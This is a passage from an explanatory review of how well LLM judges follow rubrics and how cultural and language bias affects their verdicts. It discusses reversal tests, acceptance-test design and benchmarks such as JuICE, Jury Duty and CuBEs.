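or about 900. Claims in the same critique aren't independent, because a judge that misreads the source once may make several related mistakes. With three claims per critique and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number rises by 40%, to about 1,260. That means 420 critiques per prompt and about 10,000 claims for all eight. If two people spent a minute on each claim, they would need around 340 hours for one judge model. Using the same outputs for every prompt should reduce this somewhat.

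Some of the differences between prompts would come from chance, since judges can vary between runs even with identical instructions. To measure this variation, Rao and Callison-Burch repeated their whole-rubric requests for 106 randomly chosen outputs, about 10% of the total. Repeating requests here would show whether results differ more between two prompts than between two runs of the same prompt.

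A team with less money could start with C, D, E and F, which would cost half as much. These four would separate the effects of scores and quotations, which Proof-Before-Preference introduced together.

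## Testing whether a judge follows its rubric

A judge can fill in every dimension of a rubric without applying the criteria. Suppose a judge answers "no" to all six accuracy questions in the library prompt, whatever the summary contains. It would give the library summary a 3 and write "No accuracy errors." A program that checks the score against the answers would accept this reply. Five of the six answers are correct, and if most summaries are sound, the judge's answers will usually match people's.

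To expose such a judge, a tester changes one thing at a time and checks whether the verdict responds as it should:

| Change | Example | The answer to the Monday question should |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the response | Replace "is open daily" with "closes on Mondays" | Change |
| Reverse the criterion | Ask whether the summary avoids saying or implying that the library opens on Mondays | Change |
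| Reword the criterion | Ask whether the summary states or suggests Monday opening | Stay the same |
| Reorder the rubric | Put the Monday question first | Stay the same |
| Change nothing | Run the same prompt again | Stay the same |

The last row is a baseline, since judges sometimes change their verdicts when rerun on the same input. If 6% of verdicts change on a rerun and 8% change after a rewording, the rewording accounts for about two percentage points.

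Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a tester needs both kinds of result. They define two measures:

S = share of neutral edits that leave the verdict the same

R = share of meaningful edits that change the verdict

The judge that always answers "no" has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both are useless, but averaging S and R would give each 0.5. R also includes changes in the wrong direction, so it is safer to count only changes in the right direction.

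### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B as a judge of whether answers from four small models met about 43,000 physician-written criteria from HealthBench. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the patient's question or the answer.

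The classifier's balanced accuracy was 80 to 88% on criteria held back from training. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on "met" cases and on "not met" cases, so always guessing the same verdict scores 50%.

A perfect judge could produce the same result if some criteria are harder to meet than others. Suppose answers meet half of the criteria 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A classifier that can tell the easy criteria from the hard ones will predict a perfect judge's verdicts correctly 90% of the time without access to the answers. The criteria that the judge marked "not met" were also longer on average, and a longer criterion often has more requirements.

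Training the same classifier on physicians' verdicts would help separate the two explanations. If the judge's verdicts were much easier to predict than the physicians', the judge would probably be relying too much on the wording of the criterion.

### Reversing the answer or the criterion

Bagaria and colleagues recognised that difficulty could explain their first result, so they also ran two reversal tests. In one, Mistral-7B wrote an answer meant to satisfy a criterion and another meant to violate it. In the other, which used answers from Gemma and Llama, Mistral-7B reversed the criterion and the answer stayed the same.

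| Result | Answer reversed (493 pairs) | Criterion reversed, Gemma (1,000 pairs) | Criterion reversed, Llama (999 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed as it should | 37.7% | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Verdict changed the wrong way | 17.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| "Met" both times | 21.7% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| "Not met" both times | 22.7% | 82.4% | 64.7% |

When the answer was reversed, the verdict stayed the same in 44.4% of pairs. The paper's text gives 39.6%, which doesn't match its own counts. Both verdicts were right in 37.7% of pairs, only a little better than the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each answer.

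Tests on pairs are strict, though, because the judge must get both verdicts right. The judge was right about 60% of the time on individual answers. If its verdicts were independent, it would pass only about 36% of pairs, and a judge with 90% accuracy would pass 81%.

Mistral may also have caused some of the failures. If it couldn't write an answer that met a demanding medical criterion, the judge was right to keep its verdict. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, so faulty pairs probably don't explain most of the failures. Even if a fifth of the pairs were faulty and the judge failed all of those, it would have passed only 47% of the rest.

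The results for reversed criteria are harder to interpret, because in nearly all the failures the judge marked both the original and the reversed criterion "not met", which can be correct. For example, an answer that doesn't mention seeing a doctor meets neither "advises the patient to see a doctor today" nor the reversed criterion "advises the patient to wait". Only a strict opposite, such as "does not advise the patient to see a doctor today", guarantees that exactly one of the two is met. The 16.8% and 32.2% figures are therefore weaker evidence against the judge than the 37.7%.

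### The same kinds of test on stronger judges

Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model. No study seems to have run both reversal tests on a frontier judge, but several have made similar changes with stronger models.

Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims and asked seven judges whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more confident, for example by deleting "may". Three annotators labelled every edit, and the researchers kept only those that a majority agreed had changed the meaning as intended. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of neutral edits but changed it after only 31.9% of meaningful ones.

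Deleting a hedge changed 21.0% of verdicts, while extending a claim to another domain changed 44.5%. These edits were deliberately small, so the judges might do much better on a plain contradiction such as "open daily". But a judge with this weakness could easily miss the difference between "may close on Mondays" and "closes on Mondays".

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, changed the standard instead. Their judges decided whether an AI agent's actions broke a safety policy, first under a strict version of the policy and then under a lenient one. The researchers also reworded the policy, and three annotators had to agree that each rewrite meant the same as the original.

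| Judge | Verdicts that changed on a rerun | Extra changes after equivalent rewrites | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 35.0% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, 515 went from unsafe to safe. A judge that ignored the policy wouldn't produce that pattern, so these judges do respond to the criteria.

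Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react about as strongly to rewrites that keep the policy's meaning as to real changes in the policy, but in their own figures the real changes had a far larger effect on every judge. They also rate GPT-5.6-sol as "fragile", entirely because 31% of its changed verdicts came from equivalent rewrites of clear-cut cases. But rewriting changed its verdicts no more often than rerunning the prompt did, so those changes look like ordinary noise. The weaker judges have a more serious problem. For example, moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts.

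Even the numbers on the scale can matter. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed scales so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converted the scores back:

converted score = lowest score + highest score − reversed score

On a set of news summaries, GPT-5.4 gave the same score in 86.2% of cases when given the original prompt again and in 81.9% when the scale was reversed. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell much further, from 90.1% to 65.2%.

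Six of the seven judges were most stable on consistency, which requires checking a summary against its source, and least stable on coherence or relevance. This fits the idea that judges can apply a criterion faithfully more easily when they have something to check. The exception, GPT-5.4, dropped most on consistency, so the pattern may not hold for newer models.

Averaging the scores from both scales brought judges closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, but the gains were small and the cost of judging doubled. Some of the gain could come from averaging two runs rather than from using two different scales.

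Rewording a rubric can change how harsh judges are relative to one another. When Sunkavalli paraphrased an English essay rubric, the new ranking of 11 judges by harshness had a correlation of only 0.56 with the original. With a Portuguese paraphrase, the correlation was 0.89. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reports that RULERS stayed fairly stable under rewording.

### When judges use their own definitions

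A judge can also respond to changes in the text but apply the wrong criterion. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that judges often replace the definition in the prompt with their own and mix up dimensions such as fluency and relevance. Theirs is a position paper, and the main experiment behind this claim comes from Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*

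Hu and colleagues defined 11 aspects of quality and designed 18 ways to damage a text, each aimed at a particular aspect. A judge that distinguishes the aspects should lower the score for the damaged one and leave unrelated scores alone. The judges they tested confused the aspects, but those judges were models from early 2024, which are a poor guide to current ones.

The same method works for the library summary. If a tester changes 40,000 books to 50,000, the accuracy score should fall, and the completeness and clarity scores should stay the same. This test is more direct than the halo measure, which detects correlated scores but can't identify which one is wrong.

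Researchers can cause some of the confusion between dimensions by how they define them. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how several studies defined fluency for the same collection of news summaries. The original annotators assessed whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. A later study asked a judge which summary was "more fluent relative to the passage". Whether a sentence is grammatical doesn't depend on the passage, so a judge that mixed fluency with relevance might only have been following its prompt.

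A judge also has to use its own priorities when criteria conflict and the rubric doesn't state how to resolve the conflict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines such rubrics. Suppose one library summary is accurate but omits two details, while another is complete but includes the error "open daily". With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, the complete summary wins by 0.75 to 0.67. If accuracy had a weight of 5, the accurate one would win by 0.75 to 0.69.

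If a rubric doesn't weight its dimensions and each output is better on a different one, either verdict is compatible with the rubric, so neither verdict shows that the judge failed to follow it. Tests should therefore use pairs where one output is better on at least one dimension and no worse on the others.

### RubricEval: accuracy on single criteria

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how often judges correctly decide whether a response meets a single criterion. Its 3,486 cases come from tests of instruction following, with criteria such as "at least three clues in each explanation".

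The researchers first had four models judge whole checklists and kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed. The models then judged those criteria one at a time. Cases where all four now agreed went into the Easy set. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed the four models' reasons, and cases where these two agreed went into the Hard set. The scores below are balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
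|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | Not tested | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not tested | 79.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not tested | 83.0% |
| o3 | Not tested | 84.8% |

Qwen2.5-7B scores 65.2% on the Easy set, close to its accuracy of about 60% in the reversal test. Its failure in the reversal test is therefore weak evidence about judges that score 20 points higher.

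The Hard scores need more caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four original models, and in every Hard case at least one of those four must be wrong, so the selection lowers its score. o3 helped set the labels, which probably raises its score. The labels also matched human decisions in only 85% of 160 sampled cases, so small differences between the top scores mean little.

The selection also affects the comparison between separate and combined calls. With reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it judged one criterion per call and 70.4% when it judged the whole checklist in one call. But GPT-4.1 was another of the four original models, and the Easy labels are the verdicts those models agreed on when judging one criterion at a time. On the Hard set, the difference was only 4.2 points.

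Judges can apply different standards even when the criteria are narrow. Three judges scored the same responses from one model, each assessing a whole checklist at once without giving reasons. GPT-4o passed about 80% of the criteria and GPT-5.1 about 55%. When the judges scored each criterion in a separate call and gave their reasoning, the gap between the highest and lowest judges fell from 25 points to 12.

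### An acceptance test for the library judge

Before using the library judge on real notices, its developers could start with sound summaries of different notices and make one change to each:

| Test | Number | What should happen | Stop deployment if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradict one detail | 100 pairs | Accuracy falls from 3 to 2, the matching question gets a "yes", and the other scores stay the same | More than 4 pairs fail |
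| Remove one detail | 100 pairs | Completeness falls from 3 to 2, and the other scores stay the same | More than 4 pairs fail |
| Reword or reorder the questions | 300 summaries, 6 versions of the prompt | The accuracy score stays the same | Changes exceed those on a rerun by more than 5 points |

A pair also fails if the judge invents a fault in the sound summary. The two kinds of error need separate limits because judges can be much worse at spotting omissions, as they were in the planted-error tests.

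With a limit of four failures, a judge that fails 10% of pairs has a 2% chance of passing each test, while one that fails 2% has a 95% chance. A developer who plans to publish critiques without an editor should set a stricter limit.

The figures for rewording follow Weng and colleagues, who used the same five-point threshold and calculated that 300 cases would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that three phrasings are too few to estimate precisely how much the wording matters, so six is a reasonable start. The developers should also run the original prompt three times to measure how much the results vary when the wording stays the same.

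They could then ask the strict opposite of the Monday question for 100 of the summaries. If the judge fails, they should check the reversed question before rejecting the judge, since the negative wording may be the problem.

The 200 pairs take 1,200 calls, because each of the 400 summaries needs one call for each of the three dimensions. Testing accuracy with the six reworded or reordered prompts takes 1,800, the three runs of the original prompt take 900, and the reversed question takes 100. All 4,000 calls should cost only a few dollars with a cheap judge. The main expense is having people check the edits. When Chen and colleagues had a model pad sentences without changing their meaning, it added phrases such as "as is well known". Annotators decided that about two-thirds of the 46 padded sentences in the first batch no longer made the same claim.

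The developers should keep the 200 pairs and run them again whenever the judge model changes. In Sunkavalli's study, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered essay scores by an average of 133 points out of 1,000. Rescoring 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but the smallest change required about 100 essays.

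## Cultural bias in judges and what a cultural rubric changes

An acceptance test with planted errors works only if the testers know what counts as an error. They can check every detail of the library summary against the notice, but a story set in Indonesia has no such source. A reader in Jakarta may easily spot faults in the story that the developer and the judge miss.

"Cultural bias" in a judge can mean at least three things:

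- The judge misses errors that local readers notice.
- The judge prefers one culture's expectations where another's are just as reasonable.
- The judge is less reliable in some languages, whatever the text is about.

These problems can occur separately. A judge may describe Korean customs accurately and still mark down a Korean business letter because of a bias toward American informality. Another may give erratic scores in Odia even when the text is about arithmetic. A gap between a judge's scores for Western and Chinese art could come from any of the three problems, or from a real difference in quality.

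### Thick and thin errors

A thin cultural error is a wrong fact that anyone can look up. For example, a response in *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural mistakes in AI writing, mentions an undergraduate degree in environmental science at Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia, but the university doesn't offer one.

A thick cultural error is a wrong connotation, poor fit or missing context that locals notice even though no fact is wrong. One story in the benchmark calls the scent of jasmine "typically a harbinger of peace". To many Indonesian readers, especially Javanese ones, a sudden smell of jasmine suggests spirits and death, so the sentence sets the wrong mood. The word "thick" comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's "thick description", which interprets what an act means to the people involved.

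Fact-checking won't find most thick errors. JuICE tested a system that extracts the cultural claims in a response and searches for evidence for each. Its F1 was 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search. In 2,122 sentences, the search results supported a claim even though the benchmark marks an error in the same passage. For example, one response correctly described *han* as a Korean concept of collective grief and sorrow, but used it as if it meant mourning the dead specifically.

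Requiring quotations has the same limitation. A quotation can prove that the story mentions jasmine, but not what the scent means to its readers.

### What judges miss

The JuICE team collected everyday requests for stories, ideas and advice, each set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh. Three language models answered them in English and in the country's main language, which produced 1,050 query-response pairs. Another model corrected the grammar so that small slips wouldn't dominate the results. The team then built the list of errors in three steps:

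1. Two native speakers and two LLM judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, independently marked the errors in each response and explained them.
2. The other native speaker checked each error that a person had found, and both native speakers checked each error that a model had found.
3. An error stayed on the list only if everyone who checked it agreed.

The work took 44 native speakers and left 7,470 validated error spans, or marked passages, of which about 40% are thick errors.

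The team then asked ten judges to find the errors. A flag counted as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with a validated span:

overlap = words in both spans / words in either span

The overlap had to exceed 0.2. These are the five judges with the highest F1:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.465 | 0.554 | 0.505 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.478 | 0.516 | 0.496 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.386 | 0.578 | 0.463 |
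| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.551 | 0.362 | 0.437 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.595 | 0.340 | 0.430 |

Even the best judge missed nearly half of the validated errors, and more than half of its flags matched none of them. Newer models have since appeared, but these were strong judges in the spring of 2026.

Thick errors were harder to find. The next table gives the range of recall across the six judges with the highest F1.

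| Kind of error | Type | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language mistake | Thin | 0.36–0.72 |
| Wrong cultural fact | Thin | 0.38–0.69 |
| Concept drawn too broadly or narrowly | Thick | 0.28–0.47 |
| Wrong connotation | Thick | 0.25–0.55 |
| Missing cultural context | Thick | 0.19–0.31 |

The low recall for missing context may have less to do with culture than it seems. Judges may be bad at noticing omissions of any kind, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also struggled with them in the planted-error tests, which did not involve culture. The categories are also blurry. Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned most of them, and its agreement with people was moderate (a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.59 between two people). One example under "missing context" is a football fan in a Seoul sports bar who holds a soda instead of a beer, which looks more like a wrong detail than a missing one.

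The overall scores are probably too high for some judges, because models helped to write the list of errors the judges were scored against. People marked an average of 2.3 errors per response, while Gemini 3 Pro marked 4.9 and GPT-5.1 marked 3.3. Later models from the same families may well find the same errors. No judge's recall exceeded 0.48 on the errors that people found. Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors people marked, compared with 39.1% of those Gemini marked and 24.0% of those GPT marked.

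Judges did worst on responses about the United States. Averaged over 14 models, their F1 score was 0.21 on these responses, compared with 0.42 on Bengali responses about Bangladesh. The higher score doesn't mean that the models understand Bangladesh better, because the Bengali responses contained many simple mistakes in language, which are easier to spot, whereas 69.7% of the errors that people found in the American responses were thick.

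### What the taxonomy changed

The same study includes a direct test of whether cultural criteria make a judge's criticisms better grounded. The basic prompt told Gemma 4 31B to look for cultural or linguistic errors. Other prompts added definitions of seven kinds of error, worked examples, or both. The examples consisted of two paragraphs for each kind of error and two with no errors. As a control, one prompt had examples of thin errors only. The team wrote four versions of every prompt and averaged the results:

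| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.598 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Thin examples only | 0.580 | 0.339 | 0.426 |
| Definitions | 0.549 | 0.367 | 0.438 |
| Examples of all kinds | 0.521 | 0.379 | 0.435 |
| Definitions and examples | 0.521 | 0.385 | 0.441 |

When the prompt included definitions and examples, the judge found more of the errors, but the share of its flags that matched no validated error rose from about 40% to 48%. Suppose the responses contain 100 validated errors. With the basic prompt, the judge raises about 57 flags, and 34 match a validated error. With definitions and examples, it raises about 74, and 38 or 39 match, so the 17 extra flags add fewer than 5 matches.

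F1 improved by 0.010, less than the usual variation of about 0.02 between versions of the same prompt. The fall in precision stands out from that variation more clearly than the rise in recall.

With the taxonomy, the judge's recall rose by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones. Among the separate categories, only the gain for incoherence (combining real cultural elements that don't belong together) was statistically significant. Giving the judge examples of only thin errors lowered its recall in four of the five thick categories. Worked examples in a cultural rubric should therefore include subtle errors, or the judge may look mainly for obvious ones.

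Stronger judges showed the same pattern. With guidance, precision fell by about 0.04 for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, while recall rose by about 0.05. F1 fell by 0.009 for Pro and 0.016 for Flash. But recall for thick cultural errors rose more, by 0.12 for Pro and 0.10 for Flash. These figures compare the average across the three guided prompts with the basic prompt, and the team ran each prompt only once.

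Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the flags are used. An Indonesian editor can dismiss a bad flag in seconds and would probably welcome having more thick errors flagged. A system that rewrites stories automatically would act on the bad flags too.

Naming the criteria also raised the share of false complaints in the test on scientific reviews. The taxonomy test didn't ask for a score on each dimension either, so it doesn't show what separate scores would add.

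### When an unvalidated flag is not a hallucination

JuICE lists errors that native speakers agreed on, but it doesn't claim to list every error. If a judge flags an error that isn't on the list, its precision falls, even if every Indonesian reader would agree with the flag. We therefore can't conclude that 48% of the guided judge's flags were critique hallucinations.

Many of Gemini 3.1 Pro's unmatched flags probably point to errors that nobody had put forward for checking. Its measured precision was only 0.465, but when native speakers checked the flags from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, they accepted 84 to 93% of them, depending on the model, country and language. Gemini 3.1 Pro is unlikely to be that much worse than its predecessor.

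The checkers may also have been too generous to the newer judges. They accepted only 64 to 87% of the errors that other native speakers had found. Perhaps people had marked subtler problems, on which opinions differ, or perhaps a model's fluent explanation is persuasive. The newer judges' true precision could lie anywhere between these acceptance rates and the measured precision.

Disagreement within a country also creates unvalidated flags. If only one of the two checkers objects to a phrase, the phrase isn't on the list, and a judge that flags it loses precision. A judge can also find a real error but mark too much or too little of the sentence.

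The opposite mistake is also possible, because the overlap measure compares only the locations of the flags. A judge could object to the jasmine by falsely claiming that the flower doesn't grow in Indonesia and still get credit for finding the error.

Let s be the share of unvalidated flags that are in fact sound. The share of all flags that are unsound is then

0.40 × (1 − s) with the basic prompt

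0.48 × (1 − s) with definitions and examples

If s is 0.5 in both cases, unsound flags rise from 20% to 24%. They would stay at 20% only if s rose to about 0.58. It could rise that much, because the taxonomy encourages the judge to look for subtle errors, which the annotators were more likely to overlook. To test this, local readers would need to check the unmatched flags from both prompts, and the judge's reasons for them, without knowing which prompt produced them.

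### Whose expectations a judge matches

JuICE tests whether judges find errors that locals agree on. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where people from two cultures reasonably disagree. For example, Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China often see it as fresh and reliable, so no single score for a picture of such a meal is correct.

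The benchmark has 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture, half American and half Chinese, each with a question about how good or appropriate something looks. Five American and five Chinese annotators answered from 1 to 5. Agreement within each group was good (0.86 and 0.74 on a measure where 1 is perfect), but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12. Both groups recognised which culture an image showed, so their disagreement was about how good or appropriate it looked.

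Six judges that accept images rated every item under ten prompts. The table gives their average distance from each group's ratings.

| Images | Distance from American ratings | Distance from Chinese ratings |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

Much of the judges' apparent agreement with Chinese tastes comes from their tendency to give high scores. Depending on the judge, only 6 to 16% of ratings were a 1 or a 2. Suppose the Americans give the convenience-store meal a 2 and the Chinese annotators give it a 4. A judge that gives every picture a 4 will match the Chinese rating and miss the American one by two points, even though its scores don't reflect either country's tastes.

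As Lee and colleagues point out, the direction of the tilt therefore depends on which items the researchers chose. With pictures that the Chinese group disliked more, the same generous judge would appear to lean American. The judges scored American images only 0.16 points higher than Chinese ones, whereas the American annotators preferred the American images by 2.20 points and the Chinese annotators preferred the Chinese images by 0.85.

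Lee and colleagues then tried to shift the judges in three ways:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese instead of English | Correlations with human ratings moved by less than 0.06 |
| A persona ("You are an American") | Distance from a culture's own ratings of its images was 0.81 with a matching persona and 1.09 with the other one |
| Five images with human ratings | On Chinese images, judges moved slightly further from the American ratings, even when Americans had rated the examples |

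Personas helped most, but even when the prompt told judges to answer as Americans, five of the six stayed closer to the Chinese ratings on Chinese images. Rated examples with one image for each score from 1 to 5 did not lead judges to use the low scores more often. The share of 1s and 2s on Chinese images stayed between 11 and 13%, and the share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 points.

The developer's country made little difference. Three of the judges came from American companies and three from Chinese ones, but all six leaned towards the Chinese ratings on Chinese images, and the two groups differed by only about 0.1 points.

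Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges avoid low scores and default to one culture's norms. The second conclusion is less secure, because the reluctance to give low scores persisted and could also explain the remaining tilt toward one culture. Even with the strongest American persona, judges gave a 1 or a 2 only 22 to 27% of the time when the Americans had rated an image that low. Quantile matching would have been a cleaner way to remove the effect of this reluctance before looking for a cultural preference.

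Calibration is difficult here because someone has to choose which human scores to use. Fitting the judge to the American ratings would lower the meal's score, while fitting it to the Chinese ratings would keep it high. Averaging the two would give a 3, which neither group chose. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately, which seems right whenever the groups really disagree. Their judges replied with a single digit, so the study provides no evidence about critiques.

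### Standards of behaviour in 12 countries

*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) studied a similar disagreement about how AI systems should behave. Sixty annotators, five from each of 12 countries, each read 31 short scenarios in English and answered yes, partially or no to whether an AI system showed a fault such as stereotyping or encouraging a delusion. In the Filipino version of one scenario, the system rejects *usog*, a folk explanation of illness, but helps the user keep a record for a doctor. The question is whether giving that help endorses the belief.

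The scenarios tested 11 questions of this kind. Only one had the same majority answer in all 12 countries, and for four questions some countries gave opposite answers. For example, majorities in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter than those in the other countries about scenarios that invoked a stereotype.

Four LLM judges then read the same scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed most with the majority answers, with a weighted kappa of 0.633, and the much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.631. Ayad and colleagues say the judges tended towards a single "modal" view and their answers varied less between countries than people's did.

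Some of the variation between people may not be cultural, though. Annotators from the same country often disagreed, with a weighted kappa of 0.28 overall, ranging from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria. When five people agree so weakly, a different five could easily produce a different majority. The scenarios also varied by country, so a German and a Filipino annotator could give different answers because they had read different stories. A judge whose answers vary less than these majorities might be insensitive to culture, or just less noisy.

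In a later experiment in the study, a model simulated users from each country. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.78 out of 10 for political bias when the scenarios specified no country, and averaged 2.72 across the 12 countries. The scenarios and the model's replies also differed between these conditions, so the six-point gap doesn't measure how wrong judges are without cultural context. Political scenarios with no country tended to be about American conservatives and progressives, while others brought in religion or colonial history. To measure how cultural context affects a judge, a researcher would have to keep the conversations fixed and change only the judge's instructions.

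### The same labels, different verdicts

Judges given the same cultural categories may still apply them differently. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer 100 English questions about food, festivals, manners and daily life. Eight models then labelled each answer as unbiased or as leaning towards a particular culture, such as Western or East Asian.

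| Judge | Answers labelled unbiased |
|---|---|
| GLM4 | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 60% |
| Qwen-32B | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% |
| Mistral | 17% |
| Llama-70B | 10% |

The answers were the same each time, so the judges must have applied very different ideas of how much cultural preference counts as bias. A developer could make GPT-4o look almost perfectly neutral or heavily biased just by choosing the judge. Anchors with examples might narrow the range of the judges' scores, but the study didn't test this.

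Tan and colleagues also had judges with different cultural personas vote on each answer, and 69% of the answers were rated unbiased. The voting rule makes that result more likely, because ties count as "no bias". If two judges vote "no bias", two vote "Western" and one votes "East Asian", the answer is rated unbiased. The personas may also be a poor substitute for people from those cultures, since personas only partly shifted the judges in *Jury Duty*.

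### Weaker judging in some languages

A judge can be accurate about a culture and still evaluate text in its language poorly. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges across several languages or in languages with little training data. Twenty-three of them compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but some left out the languages where the judge was most likely to fail. One project built a judge for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. Three others used judges in languages such as Nepali and Yorùbá without checking them against human or reference labels.

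Where researchers did check, the results were often poor. One study in the review gave judges equivalent material in 25 languages and found that agreement between their verdicts was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Larger models and multilingual training didn't clearly help. Another study, on Indian languages, found an average agreement of 0.49 between GPT-4 and people when the judge compared two answers, but only 0.31 when it scored answers one at a time. Bengali and Odia were among the weakest. In a third study, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when people disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts, which makes a system look better than it is in the languages where it serves users worst.

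More detailed instructions may not close this gap. In another study the review covers, GPT-4 came closest to human evaluators when it had detailed instructions, but performance was still worse in languages such as Bengali.

Many of these judges are old, and newer ones are probably better, but the JuICE results, which include models from 2026, suggest that the problem persists. The share of thick errors that judges found was 7.1 percentage points higher in English responses about Indonesia than in Indonesian-language ones. For thin errors, the gap was 3.2 points. The English and Indonesian errors may have differed in difficulty, so these gaps don't measure language skill alone. Models built for Korea or Southeast Asia didn't beat the strongest general models, even in the languages of those regions.

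A prompt that works in English needs to be tested again in other languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends validating both the judge and the prompting strategy in each language before deployment. The review adds that developers should keep people involved for at least a sample and record which population those people represent.

### What a cultural rubric can and cannot do

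The main argument for a cultural rubric is that it makes expectations explicit. A free-form judge that criticizes a story may be applying American expectations without anyone noticing. If those expectations are written in the rubric, an Indonesian reader can see them and object.

A rubric's usefulness depends on how much local knowledge its author puts into it. The JuICE taxonomy tells the judge to look for wrong connotations, but not what jasmine connotes. A local author could write items that do, such as these for Indonesian stories:

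| General category | Item with local knowledge |
|---|---|
| Connotation | Does the story treat a sudden scent of jasmine simply as a sign of peace? |
| Boundaries of a concept | Does it treat "religious activities" as meaning only Islamic study? |
| Missing context | Does it give an incomplete list of the six officially recognised religions? |

A judge that knows little about Indonesia could answer these questions. But the next story may misuse a different flower, so this rubric also needs an open item, such as "Is anything else culturally out of place?" To answer that, the judge must rely on what it already knows, and if it knows too little, the question may lead it to invent an objection. The JuICE paper makes a similar point, that prompts help a model apply the cultural knowledge it has but can't replace knowledge it lacks.

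The main argument against a cultural rubric is that it can turn one group's expectations into the standard for everyone. JuICE recruited its annotators largely through universities. In South Korea, 80% of them were under 25 and 90% were women, while in Bangladesh 93% were men. Older Koreans or Bangladeshi women might object to different things. Even the item about jasmine reflects Javanese associations. A judge that applied it to every Indonesian story could mark down a writer from another island for describing the scent as people there experience it. The rubric would make the judge repeat this mistake every time, rather than occasionally as a free-form judge might.

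These objections apply to some items more than others. One local author with the course list can settle a factual item, such as whether a university offers a degree. Items about connotation or good taste need authors from more than one region and generation. If they still disagree, the rubric can include both views and return two scores, such as a 2 by American expectations and a 4 by Chinese ones for the convenience-store meal. The critique should then name the expectation behind each objection, so the writer can decide whether the intended readers share it.

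## Scoring art critiques across six traditions

VULCA, a framework released in January 2026, has a separate list of local expectations for each of six artistic traditions (Chinese, Western, Japanese, Korean, Islamic and Indian). *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 15 vision-language models. The models critiqued 294 artworks in Chinese and English, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the critiques.

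The judge scores the art critiques and returns only numbers. The study also doesn't test the same judge on the same critiques in free form, without the rubric. It therefore shows how to build a cultural rubric with separate scores, but not that the rubric reduced hallucination or bias.

Yu and colleagues revised the paper in February 2026, and several results changed, including the size of the cultural gap.

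### Five levels, from description to philosophy

The rubric divides cultural understanding into five levels. Each tradition has its own items at each level, such as these:

| Level | Chinese art | Western art |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Visual perception | Negative space | Perspective |
| 2. Technique | Texture strokes | Brushwork |
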